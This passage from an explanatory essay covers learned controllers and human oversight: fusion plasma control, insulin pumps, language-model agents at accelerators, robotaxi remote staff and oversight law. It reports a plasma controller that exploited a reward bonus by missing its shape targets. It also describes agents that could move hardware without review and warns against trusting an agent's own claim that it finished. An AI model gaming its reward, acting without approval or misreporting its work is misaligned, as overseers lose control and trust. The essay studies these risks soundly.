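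The first networks held the plasma's centre well, but with stronger heating than in the reference case, the plasma swelled and its outer edge moved noticeably closer to the wall. This is another case of distribution shift, because the simulator included no extra heating and the plasma had always cooled down in the simulated runs. For the second series, the team held the temperature and pressure steady within each run and varied them widely between runs. The new networks kept the shape within 1.5 centimetres and the centre within 1 centimetre, even when the heating changed. Each network works with only one wiring arrangement of the coils. Staff at DIII-D can change the arrangement between experiments, usually when they need another shape.

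*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) counts five tokamaks for which researchers have demonstrated magnetic control by reinforcement learning, some of them only in simulation. The paper's own controller, for the Chinese tokamak EAST, is also demonstrated in simulation. Its learned policy acts on an estimate of the plasma's state instead of working end to end. The network receives the plasma's current, density and reconstructed shape, along with the targets, and must grow a small plasma that touches the wall into one that does not.

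In 1,024 simulated tests, it achieved this transition 86% of the time and kept the plasma free to the end 58% of the time. For the highest third of target currents, the rates were 59% and 28%. Adishchev and colleagues believe that many of those targets are impossible without external heating. They may be right, but one controller's failures are not enough to tell whether a target is impossible or only difficult.

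In the same study, the designers gave the controller a large bonus for reaching the free-hanging state, because otherwise it could earn a good reward by leaving the plasma against the wall. With the bonus, nearly every version of the controller stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified. An engineer reading only the targets would not have expected this. The team suspects that the odd shape makes the transition smoother, but the bonus also made it worthwhile to miss the shape target for a while.

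### A network in place of an optimiser: insulin

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin and have to dose it themselves. Too little leaves their blood glucose high, which damages the body over years, and too much can make them lose consciousness within the hour. An automated insulin delivery system takes over part of this work. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a program calculates a dose and a pump delivers it, typically every five minutes. The pump cannot take insulin back out, so the controller cannot undo a dose that is too large.

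A team led by Boris Kovatchev at the University of Virginia built a neural network to do the same job as its existing controller, which calculated each dose by model predictive control. The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), describes the network as an implementation of the existing controller and gives safety and feasibility as the aim. Both the original controller and the neural network version were experimental devices.

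Fifteen adults used each controller for 20 hours in a hotel, in random order. *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds* (Medical Xpress, 2024) reports that their glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, a difference of 12 minutes over 20 hours. Because every participant used both controllers, differences between people cancel out, which makes this the cleanest comparison among the systems in this section. But the trial was short and closely supervised, and 15 people are too few to detect a rare dangerous dose.

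The network needed only a sixth of the computation, which matters for a pump that runs on a small battery. It was unlikely to control glucose better, because this is behaviour cloning with a program as the expert, and a perfect copy would have scored exactly the same as the program. A program is a better source of training examples than the tank operator's logbook, since engineers can use it to compute the right dose for situations that patients are seldom in.

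According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, the follow-up network AIDANET is even smaller, taking up 11 kilobytes instead of about 3,500. In 99% of cases, its small doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units of insulin, and below a glucose level of 70 milligrams per decilitre they did not differ at all. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports that when six adults used AIDANET for a week of ordinary life, their glucose was in range 66.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% in a week with their usual devices. With only six people, that difference could easily be chance.

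### Why many pumps still ask about lunch

Most insulin systems on the market rely on users to announce meals, usually with an estimate of the carbohydrates. Glucose begins to rise only after a meal, and injected insulin takes a while to work, so a controller that responds only once the sensor shows the rise delivers insulin late.

A delivery of cold water puts the tank in the same position. Suppose it will cool the water by 6 degrees during the next minute. Without notice of the delivery, the controller leaves the heater unchanged, and the 6-degree deviation eventually adds a penalty of 2 × 36 = 72. If the operator announces the delivery, the best response is to turn the heater up by 3 at once. The penalty is then 18 for the heater and 18 for the remaining 3-degree deviation, a total of 36. The announcement halves the penalty with the same control rule and heater.

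A network cannot make up for a missing meal announcement by processing past glucose readings better, unless it can infer an eating habit from them. In *The CRUMB study*, adolescents ate breakfast with and without announcing it to their devices. Two hours later, their glucose had risen by an average of 31 milligrams per decilitre after an announced breakfast and 72 after an unannounced one. After four hours, the difference had almost gone.

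Software can try to detect a meal from the rise in glucose. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of such methods, both learned and hand-written. The median method found 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were real, but detection took 25 to 40 minutes. Software could also learn when a person usually eats. A trial with 35 adults, described in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, tested this approach and found no significant improvement after meals.

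The best evidence that people can stop announcing meals comes from a version of OpenAPS, an open-source system that uses no neural network and was written by people with diabetes and their relatives. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) summarises a trial in which adults using it either kept announcing meals or stopped for 12 weeks. Those who stopped spent 66% of the time with their glucose in the target range, compared with 69% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 2.2 percentage points, with a plausible range from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 better, which met the trial's standard for being not meaningfully worse. The results are preliminary, and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

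In January 2026, Lal and colleagues found that no regulator had cleared a commercial system for use without meal announcements, though manufacturers are still working on one. In November, MiniMed (2026) announced clearance of a new pump that can add insulin when a user forgets or underestimates a meal dose, but described its fully closed-loop technology as investigational. *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared* still calls Tandem Diabetes Care's controller, which grew out of work at the University of Virginia, a "hybrid closed-loop" technology. The protocol *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* sets out a 26-week trial with 244 adults who have type 2 diabetes.

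A partial solution is to ask users for less information. *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery* describes a device called iLet, whose users only say which meal they are eating and whether it is "usual", "more" or "less". Adolescents using another system, the MiniMed 780G, had glucose in the target range 73% of the time with simplified meal announcements and 80% when they counted carbohydrates.

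"Fully closed-loop" is used about as loosely as "autonomous". Lal and colleagues report that some people use it for any system without meal announcements, others only for a system that needs no input at all, and others only when no human oversees the device. In the terms used here, a pump designed to rely on meal announcements is an automated system with the user as one of its sensors, however little the user types in.

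### Valves at a distillation column

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. At a chemical plant in Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials, experienced operators set some of a column's valves by hand because conventional controllers could not do the job. The control-system maker Yokogawa announced in March 2022 that a policy trained by reinforcement learning had controlled those valves for 35 consecutive days. The policy had to keep the product within specification and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa's engineers trained it in a simulator and compared its proposed settings with past operating data before using it at the plant. A year later, Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials announced that the plant had adopted the policy for regular use.

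This is the companies' own account of a single column. The 35-day run is good evidence that the policy can control the column in the conditions of those weeks, but weaker evidence of how it compares with a good operator. Unlike in plasma and insulin control, the learned policy took over a decision that people had been making.

### Language-model agents at particle accelerators

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) connected a language-model agent to the control system of the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California. The facility circulates electrons to produce X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. Its control system has over 230,000 channels, and when the beam is interrupted, everyone usually loses at least half an hour.

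In the main example, a user asked the agent to measure how the beam's height changes as certain magnets open and close. The agent was to move each magnet through 30 positions and back, waiting five seconds and taking five measurements at each. It first wrote a complete plan, then looked up the right channels, retrieved three days of records to find each magnet's range, and wrote one script to move the magnets and another to plot the results. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, though the measurement itself still took about an hour.

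The agent can read data by itself, but an operator must approve every command that changes the accelerator, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation. By default, the agent's scripts run in a mode that cannot write to the machine. The software can also restrict which channels a script may change and within what limits. Hellert and colleagues describe only one task in detail and do not report how often the agent's plans were wrong, so the paper shows that the arrangement works but not how reliable it is.

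At the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, whether an agent issues commands depends on the software. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoPILOT, an assistant still under development that can look up instruments and draft commands. A user reviews each draft before it runs. The paper also describes BAIT MCP, a connector that lets any compatible agent operate an instrument. Its functions for setting a device and running a measurement plan take effect as soon as an agent calls them.

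| Software | What it does without a person | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at the Advanced Light Source | Reads data, plans, writes scripts | Every command that changes the machine |
| AutoPILOT | Looks up devices, drafts commands | Every command |
| BAIT MCP | Sets devices and runs plans when an agent calls it | Nothing, unless the agent's own software asks for approval |

BAIT MCP has no approval step by design. Its designers think approval belongs in the agent's software, where the operator can see it, and that repeating it in every connector would make the rules inconsistent. This is reasonable as engineering, but, as Du and colleagues state explicitly, an agent without its own approval step will move hardware without review.

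BAIT MCP does have one protection that doesn't depend on the agent. The program that executes commands can do only one thing at a time, so it rejects a command to move a motor while a scan is running. However, it receives only the commands sent through it, so it can't detect an operator moving the same motor from another panel. Two chains would then be commanding the same actuator, as they were in the cockpit over Lake Constance, although with less at stake.

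Du and colleagues recommend that the tools enforce physical limits, rather than relying on an agent to respect them. They also recommend giving agents high-level functions, such as "acquire an image here", instead of separate control over motors, shutters and detectors. They advise against treating an agent's statement that it has finished as a record of completion, or its memory of an earlier approval as a record of that approval.

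Some accelerator agents work only in simulation and do not control a machine, so a mistake wastes computing time. *Brilliance* (2026) presents one that writes and runs simulation programs for accelerator design. With guidance from scientists, it arrived at a new arrangement of magnets, which exists only in the simulation.

### Which step was automatic already?

| System | Who or what did the step before | What learning added |
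|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | Operators, who carried out a computer's advice | Predictions good enough to act on every five minutes |
| Plasma at TCV | Conventional automatic controllers | New shapes with far less design work |
| Virginia's insulin controller | An automatic optimiser | The same doses with a sixth of the computation |
| Distillation in Japan | Operators at the valves | A rule that conventional methods had not supplied |
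| Agent at the Advanced Light Source | Experts who wrote scripts | Preparation in minutes instead of hours |

Replacing a designed step with a learned one and removing a person from the loop are separate changes, and only the distillation column clearly involved both. In the plasma and insulin controllers, that step was already automatic before anyone trained a network for it. Google first used a learned component to advise its operators, then removed them from the loop two years later. At the Advanced Light Source, a learned component took over preparation, but a person still approves the commands.

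The cases differ in whether a designed component could have done the same. At Google, engineers could have connected an ordinary optimiser to the cooling plant in the same way, so the argument for the network depends on how much better its predictions were. For plasma, a conventional method probably existed but took longer. For insulin, one certainly existed, because the network was a copy of it. Distillation is the strongest candidate for a case where learning made automation possible, but it also has the thinnest evidence.

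The amount of work left for people depends little on how much of the controller is learned. TCV's network handles every step from sensor to coil, and no person intervenes while the plasma lasts. An insulin pump controlled by a neural network may still need its user to report meals. A better network in the same role would not remove that need, but faster-acting insulin might.

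## What a person in the chain contributes

A good way to find out what a person contributes to a control system is to ask what would happen if that person left and nobody changed the software. People use "human in the loop" for both the insulin pump user who announces lunch and the operator who approves an agent's script at the Advanced Light Source. Without the announcement, the pump would still deliver insulin, but too late for the meal, whereas the accelerator's magnets would not move without the operator's approval.

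### Six roles

| Role | At the tank | If the person leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Chooses the target and the 2 in the cost | The loop keeps running with the old target |
| Supplying information | Announces a delivery of cold water | The loop keeps running but reacts late |
| Approving | Confirms each command before it reaches the heater | The heater stays at its standing setting, and the disturbances add up |
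| Vetoing | Can stop a command within a set time | Every command takes effect, including the bad ones |
| Monitoring | Watches for a stuck thermometer | Nothing changes until something breaks, and then the fault lasts longer |
| Taking over | Turns the knob when the controller shuts down | Nothing changes until the controller shuts down, and then nobody controls the water |

Approving and vetoing are levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. When the person is distracted, the safer level depends on the plant. Leaving a heater idle for ten minutes does little harm, but somebody or something has to act when an aircraft is on a collision course.

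The operator in the Tempe crash had both of the last two roles. These roles are hard to judge from experience because the person in them makes no difference on an ordinary day.

A designer can also remove the role along with the person, for example by deleting the approval step so that commands go straight to the heater. Commands then arrive sooner, but nobody can refuse one. Whether this improves the system depends on how long approval took and how good the approver's decisions were.

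### What a three-minute approval does to the tank

Leave out the disturbances and the thermometer's errors for a moment, and let the controller use the rule u = −0.5x. An operator takes d minutes to approve each command, so the heater always responds to a temperature that is d minutes old:

x(next) = x − g · x(d minutes ago)

Here g is the gain, which is 0.5 for this rule. The deviation dies out only if

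g < 2cos(dπ/(2d + 1))

The limit is 1.00 when approval takes one minute, 0.62 when it takes two and 0.45 when it takes three. A three-minute approval therefore makes the tank unstable, even though the rule and the heater have not changed.

Suppose the water suddenly becomes 4 degrees too warm. With immediate commands, the deviation falls to 2 degrees, then 1, then 0.5. With the three-minute approval, the water stays 4 degrees too warm for three minutes and then overshoots. It is 5 degrees too cold after 8 minutes, 6 too warm after 15 and 7 too cold after 22. Every command the operator approved was right for the temperature at the moment the computer recommended it.

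Lowering the gain makes the loop stable again, but it then corrects real disturbances more slowly. With the usual disturbances and a perfect thermometer, the average cost is 2 per minute without delay. A three-minute approval raises it to about 5.8, even with the best gain for this kind of rule, which is about 0.19.

The controller does better if it adds up the commands still waiting for approval, predicts the water temperature they will produce, and corrects half of the deviation that would remain. This lowers the average cost to 5. No rule can lower it further, because a command can't respond to disturbances that arrive while it is waiting. Each minute spent waiting for approval adds exactly 1 to the average cost, as much as all the thermometer's errors added.

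Like the estimator in an advisory system, the predictor needs a record of which commands the operator accepted. It also needs an accurate value for the heater's strength.

Suppose an operator's approval takes one minute and adds a penalty of 1 to each command, or 1,000 over 1,000 commands. One command in 1,000 is bad, and the operator catches every bad one and never rejects a good one. A setting that is wrong by δ degrees adds a penalty of 4δ², so approval reduces the total penalty only if the bad command is wrong by about 16 degrees or more. A simple software limit would also catch an error that large.

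Approval is more worthwhile where commands are rare and mistakes are serious. At the Advanced Light Source, a few minutes spent reading a script hardly matter when the measurement takes an hour. The tank's owner could get a similar effect by approving a range of heater settings once an hour and letting the controller choose within it, so that the fast loop runs without a person in it.

Giving the operator a veto causes the same delay as requiring approval if the controller waits for the time limit to pass before acting. The controller can avoid the delay by acting at once and letting the operator reverse the action afterwards. That works for a heater but not for an insulin pump, which cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

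### Watching a machine that works

Monitoring causes no delay, so it is the least disruptive role to give a person and probably the most common. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument against relying on it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A designer who tries to eliminate the operator, she wrote, still leaves the operator with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

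Bainbridge drew on vigilance studies from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person can't spend more than about half an hour watching a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor for problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. The traditional remedy of making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

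Taking over is harder still. Manual skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may set the process swinging, and then can't easily tell whether the fault or the attempts to correct it are causing the swings. Operators of manual plants used to come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once doesn't have that preparation.

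A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a valve on the tank starts leaking cold water, the controller turns the heater up a little each hour and the temperature stays normal. The operator learns of the leak only when the heater reaches its maximum. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor unusual changes in what they control.

Her advice depends on how much time there is. If the process can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. By this standard, Spain's hand-switched reactors were the wrong design for a cascade that took 24 seconds.

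*Ironies of Automation* supports its argument with scattered studies and a few anecdotes, such as one about a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched it to manual. Psychologists have since tested parts of the argument in the laboratory.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then let the program fail. People with poorer situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on, took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone who only reads a recommended route has to start working through the alternatives when the recommendations stop.

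Onnasch and colleagues (2014) conducted a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions and calculated a correlation between the ranks. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

| Measure | All experiments that measured it | Experiments that went from automating analysis to automating the choice of action |
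|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

Automation helped when it worked and hurt when it failed, and both effects were strongest where the computer began to choose the action. In the tank example, an operator whose screen shows "2 degrees too warm" still decides every minute what to do, but if the screen shows "turn the heater down by 1", the computer has already chosen the action.

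The −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Six experiments crossed the boundary between analysis and choice, but only two of them tested how people coped by hand after a breakdown. Ranks also don't show whether a loss was large or trivial. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students, who had no long-practised skill to lose.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an earlier experiment, suggests a different boundary. Thirty people worked with several levels of automation and went through staged failures. Their situation awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options, but they recovered less well from failures when they had stopped carrying out the actions themselves.

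Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict what happens in control rooms, because they think complex plants differ in kind from simple ones. This view is hard to refute, but it gives a designer little guidance. The laboratory results are best used as a reason to stage a failure at the actual plant, with its own operators, before relying on those operators to take over.

Research on cars has not settled the matter either. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reviewed studies of drivers who supervise partial automation and found mixed results. Some experiments found a marked increase in glances away from the road. Others found that mental workload stayed about the same as in manual driving, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that supervising a machine leaves people with too little to do.

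### Adding a person to a good program

In those experiments the automation broke down completely. More often a program keeps running but is sometimes wrong, and a person has to spot the errors. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI made decisions or created something together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. It did worse on decisions and in studies where the AI was better than the people, but it did better than either alone on creative tasks and in studies where the AI wasn't better.

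Suppose a program is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a clerk working alone would be right in 80. The clerk reviews the program's answers and overrules 15 of them, correcting 5 errors and replacing 10 right answers with wrong ones. Together they get 85 right, which is better than the clerk alone but worse than the program alone. When there are only two possible answers, overruling helps only if the clerk is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree.

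The review doesn't establish Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, because it compares the pair with the better of its two members working alone, not with a pair using an earlier model. Suppose the next version of the program is right in 96 cases, and the clerk corrects 1 error and spoils 8 right answers. The clerk does more damage than before, but the pair's score still rises from 85 to 89.

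An advisory program can also fail to save any work. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 experiment in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operator still made every decision and had to check the computer as well.

Many proposals for human oversight give people more authority as the stakes rise. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes that AI handle routine tasks alone, that people supervise tasks of moderate risk, and that a person make the final decision when the risk is high, as with surgical robots. This is reasonable when there is time to think and the person is at least as good as the program. But in a cockpit a few seconds before a collision, a rule based on risk alone would give the decision to the pilot, who is slower than the program. The paper also says that a human choice must be able to change the outcome, and many of the approvals people now give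 do not meet this condition.

### Who decides in a robotaxi?

Waymo's taxis have no human driver, but the company employs people who help the cars remotely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff send information when the driving software requests it, and the software can use or reject it. They do not watch the cars. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. With about one person for every 43 cars, they could hardly have watched them all.

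A survey by US Senator Edward J. Markey showed that other companies divide the work differently. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, summarises the answers from seven companies. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave its answers in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), and the same file contains letters from several of the others.

| Company | What its remote staff can do | Role |
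|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give a truck information or advice | Supplying information |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path around an obstacle | Supplying information |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the car proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour | Approving |
| Tesla | Drive the car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour | Taking over |

Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

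None of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles request help. Waymo wrote, in a letter in the same file as Interiano's, that the raw number is immaterial because the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anybody answers. That is a fair point, but the senator also asked in what share of cases a human answer changed the car's plan, which would directly measure the dependence on human help. Waymo did not give that figure either.

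The staffing figures don't establish how many requests the staff handled. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes of work a week. Waymo's cars were providing more than 400,000 rides a week and driving about 4 million miles, so there was at most about a minute and three-quarters of human attention for each ride. If an answer takes 10 seconds, the staff could have handled anything from almost no requests to about one per mile.

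Waymo says that remote staff play no part in avoiding collisions, and the delays make this easy to believe. A message takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel between the car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds if the staff are abroad. Because a person also needs time to look and reply, the whole exchange takes seconds. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, the car braked by itself. Afterwards, according to the NTSB, the remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb. The child reported minor injuries.

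A January 2026 case in Austin is harder to reconcile with the company's description. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked its remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB reports that an agent answered "No" and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

The car had stopped, and it moved off after the agent answered "No." Without that answer, it would have had to wait or settle the question from its own sensors. Formally, the agent only supplied information and the car made the decision, but the answer worked much like an approval, except that the agent may not have known what the car would do in response.

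All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office rightly says that this incident casts doubt on that. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it requests help because it can't resolve the situation itself, so it is poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer. The office also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. The licence is an unlikely explanation, since the agent worked in Novi, Michigan, and the staff without US licences work abroad.

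### What happens when nobody answers

Aurora says a truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no one answers its request. Waymo's cars can also look for a place to stop if they lose the connection. If these designs work as described, safety on the road doesn't depend on the remote staff, although finishing the trip may. Under the rule that classifies a system by what its designer relies on, the driving is then automatic and the taxi service as a whole is automated.

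Stopping is not always safe. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a stationary Waymo car at the scene of a shooting, with bystanders pleading with it to move. A police officer scanned a code on the car's side to reach the company and got in about 30 seconds later. Switching off the automated driving and moving the car into a garage took nearly another minute. The whole episode lasted less than three minutes, which is quick for a stranger taking over a car, but a delay that long can matter when someone needs an ambulance.

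Requests can also arrive all at once. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo's cars shut down in San Francisco during a power cut. If 700 cars needed a 10-second answer at the same moment, 70 people would take 100 seconds to answer them all, and longer if the questions were hard. Staffing that suits an average hour may be far too low when a power cut disables the city's traffic lights.

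### Closed lanes on Route 101

Remote assistance has another gap, which more staff would not fill, because an agent who waits for requests can't help a car whose software detects no problem.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in the other states too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Its rides on city streets continued.

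Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The ban will stay in place until the company shows the DMV that its fixes work.

The three cars presumably ran the same software, so it is not surprising that they all entered the same closure. Three human drivers might also follow one another into a closed lane, but they would be less likely to repeat the mistake in another city the following week. A gap in the software affects every car in the fleet, and a person watching the whole fleet could have warned the others after the first car went in.

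California's newer rules provide for this kind of warning. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes areas that driverless vehicles must leave or stay out of during a public safety incident. People supply this information without waiting for a car to request it. The rules also set standards for remote staff.

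Waymo's safety record is good on the usual measures. In its letter to the senator, the company said its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. By November it was citing 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also finds that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

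These figures do not conflict with the ban. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they don't add to the crash count, however close the cars came to the workers. Only 5 of the 15 metropolitan areas Waymo serves had freeway rides, so a fleet-wide average shows little about freeways. The figures also cover the cars together with their remote staff, so they don't show how the cars would do alone. Outsiders can't work that out unless the companies disclose how often staff intervene.

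The DMV doesn't steer or brake these cars, but its decision changed where they drive more than any remote agent could. It set the conditions under which the cars may run without a person. Waymo still tests on freeways outside California with specialists behind the wheel, which puts people back in the two roles that Bainbridge thought they would perform worst.

### When a score counts as the decision

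The Austin agent supplied only one word, but it in effect determined what the car did. Courts face the reverse case when a person signs a decision letter but a number produced by software may have in effect determined the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

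Under the GDPR, anybody can ask a company for a copy of their own data, while the duty to explain the logic of a decision is tied to automated decision-making. Wilson and colleagues go too far when they write that the right of access also depends on full automation.

Besides adding a clerk, a company might hope to keep a decision from counting as "solely" automated by splitting the work with another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. On that view, the lender's decision might not have been solely automated.

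In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant the loan. The Court gave more weight to what the outcome depended on than to who acted last.

Asking what a person contributes is close to asking what would change if they left. Suppose a low score leads to a refusal in 98 cases out of 100, whichever clerk has the file. Refusing every low score automatically would then change about two outcomes in a hundred, and it would be odd to say that the clerk decides. How strongly a lender must rely on a score before the score counts as a decision is a matter of degree, and the judgment gives no percentage.

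UK law has a similar test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in taking it. The Act is otherwise more permissive than the GDPR. It allows most solely automated decisions as long as the company tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

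The UK's data protection regulator also insists that human involvement be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues complain that papers and suppliers rarely make clear how to achieve this. The share of recommendations that a clerk overrules is a poor measure of it, because a low share could mean that the software is excellent or that the clerk isn't reading. A company could find out which by slipping in some cases that it knows to be wrong. If the clerk catches 5 out of 100, the involvement is nominal. Bainbridge warned against a related practice, artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. A few test cases a month would probably do less harm but take longer to show whether the clerk is checking.

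Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead regulates the system's design. Suppliers of high-risk AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When such a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

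A stop button that nobody could press in time would meet the wording of such a list but not its purpose, although a regulator could object by citing the word "effectively". An operator who is aware of a bias can also still be affected by it. The experiments on takeover suggest a stricter requirement, that the supplier show through tests with real operators how often they notice a failure and how long they take to respond.

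The Act has been in force since August 2024, but under the original timetable Article 14 would apply to uses such as ranking job applicants only from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027. Whether Article 14 binds a company that sells such software therefore depends on the current timetable, while Article 22 and the British test already apply to the companies that use it.

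## When a learned step may run without a person

The AI Act's oversight rules describe what a supplier must provide for the person who watches a system. They don't describe when that person could leave. For a learned component that takes over one step of a control loop, the case for running the loop with nobody in it is an argument with four premises:

1. The component does the step at least as well as the person it replaces.
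2. The conditions in use match those in which engineers tested it, or something detects the difference.
3. Something stops a bad output before it does harm.
4. No function that remains in the loop needs a person.

If all four premises are true, the loop may run automatically within the conditions the second premise covers. An owner may sometimes settle for less. A tank controller slightly worse than a good operator might still be worth having, because it costs no salary. A strong third premise can also make up for a weak first one, since a poor controller does little damage if something reliably blocks its worst commands.

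### As good as whom?

The first premise compares the learned step with the person who does the job now, at the speed the job demands. Airline crews react correctly to 58.7% of collision advisories, so the standard for comparison is that rate, which is lower than the standard in their training manual. Spain's operators could not have connected the idle reactors within 24 seconds, so even a mediocre automatic switch would have passed this test.

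Engineers can measure everyday performance in days or weeks. Rare failures are much harder. Assume that they happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour, so that the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the engineer needs a test so long that a component with exactly that rate would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time:

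e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Aviation engineers sort failures by their worst effect and set a limit for each class.

| Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit on an airliner | Test hours needed without a failure | Time with 1,000 copies running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 12 days |
| Hazardous | Once in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
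| Catastrophic | Once in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |

A single failure during testing raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out in 1993 that no software can be tested enough to show that it meets the strictest targets. Engineers get the rest of their confidence in hand-written code from its design, because they can trace each line to a requirement, but they can't trace a network's weights this way.

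Safety is easier to demonstrate on roads. American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. But a company that retrains its detector every month has to argue that the miles driven with the old version are still evidence for the new one. That is plausible after a small fix, but much less so after the network is replaced.

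Rejecting a learned component only because nobody has tested it for three billion hours would be unfair, since nobody has tested an individual pilot for that long either. The evidence about pilots comes from the record of the whole profession, in which different pilots make different mistakes, whereas copies of a program all share the same flaws.

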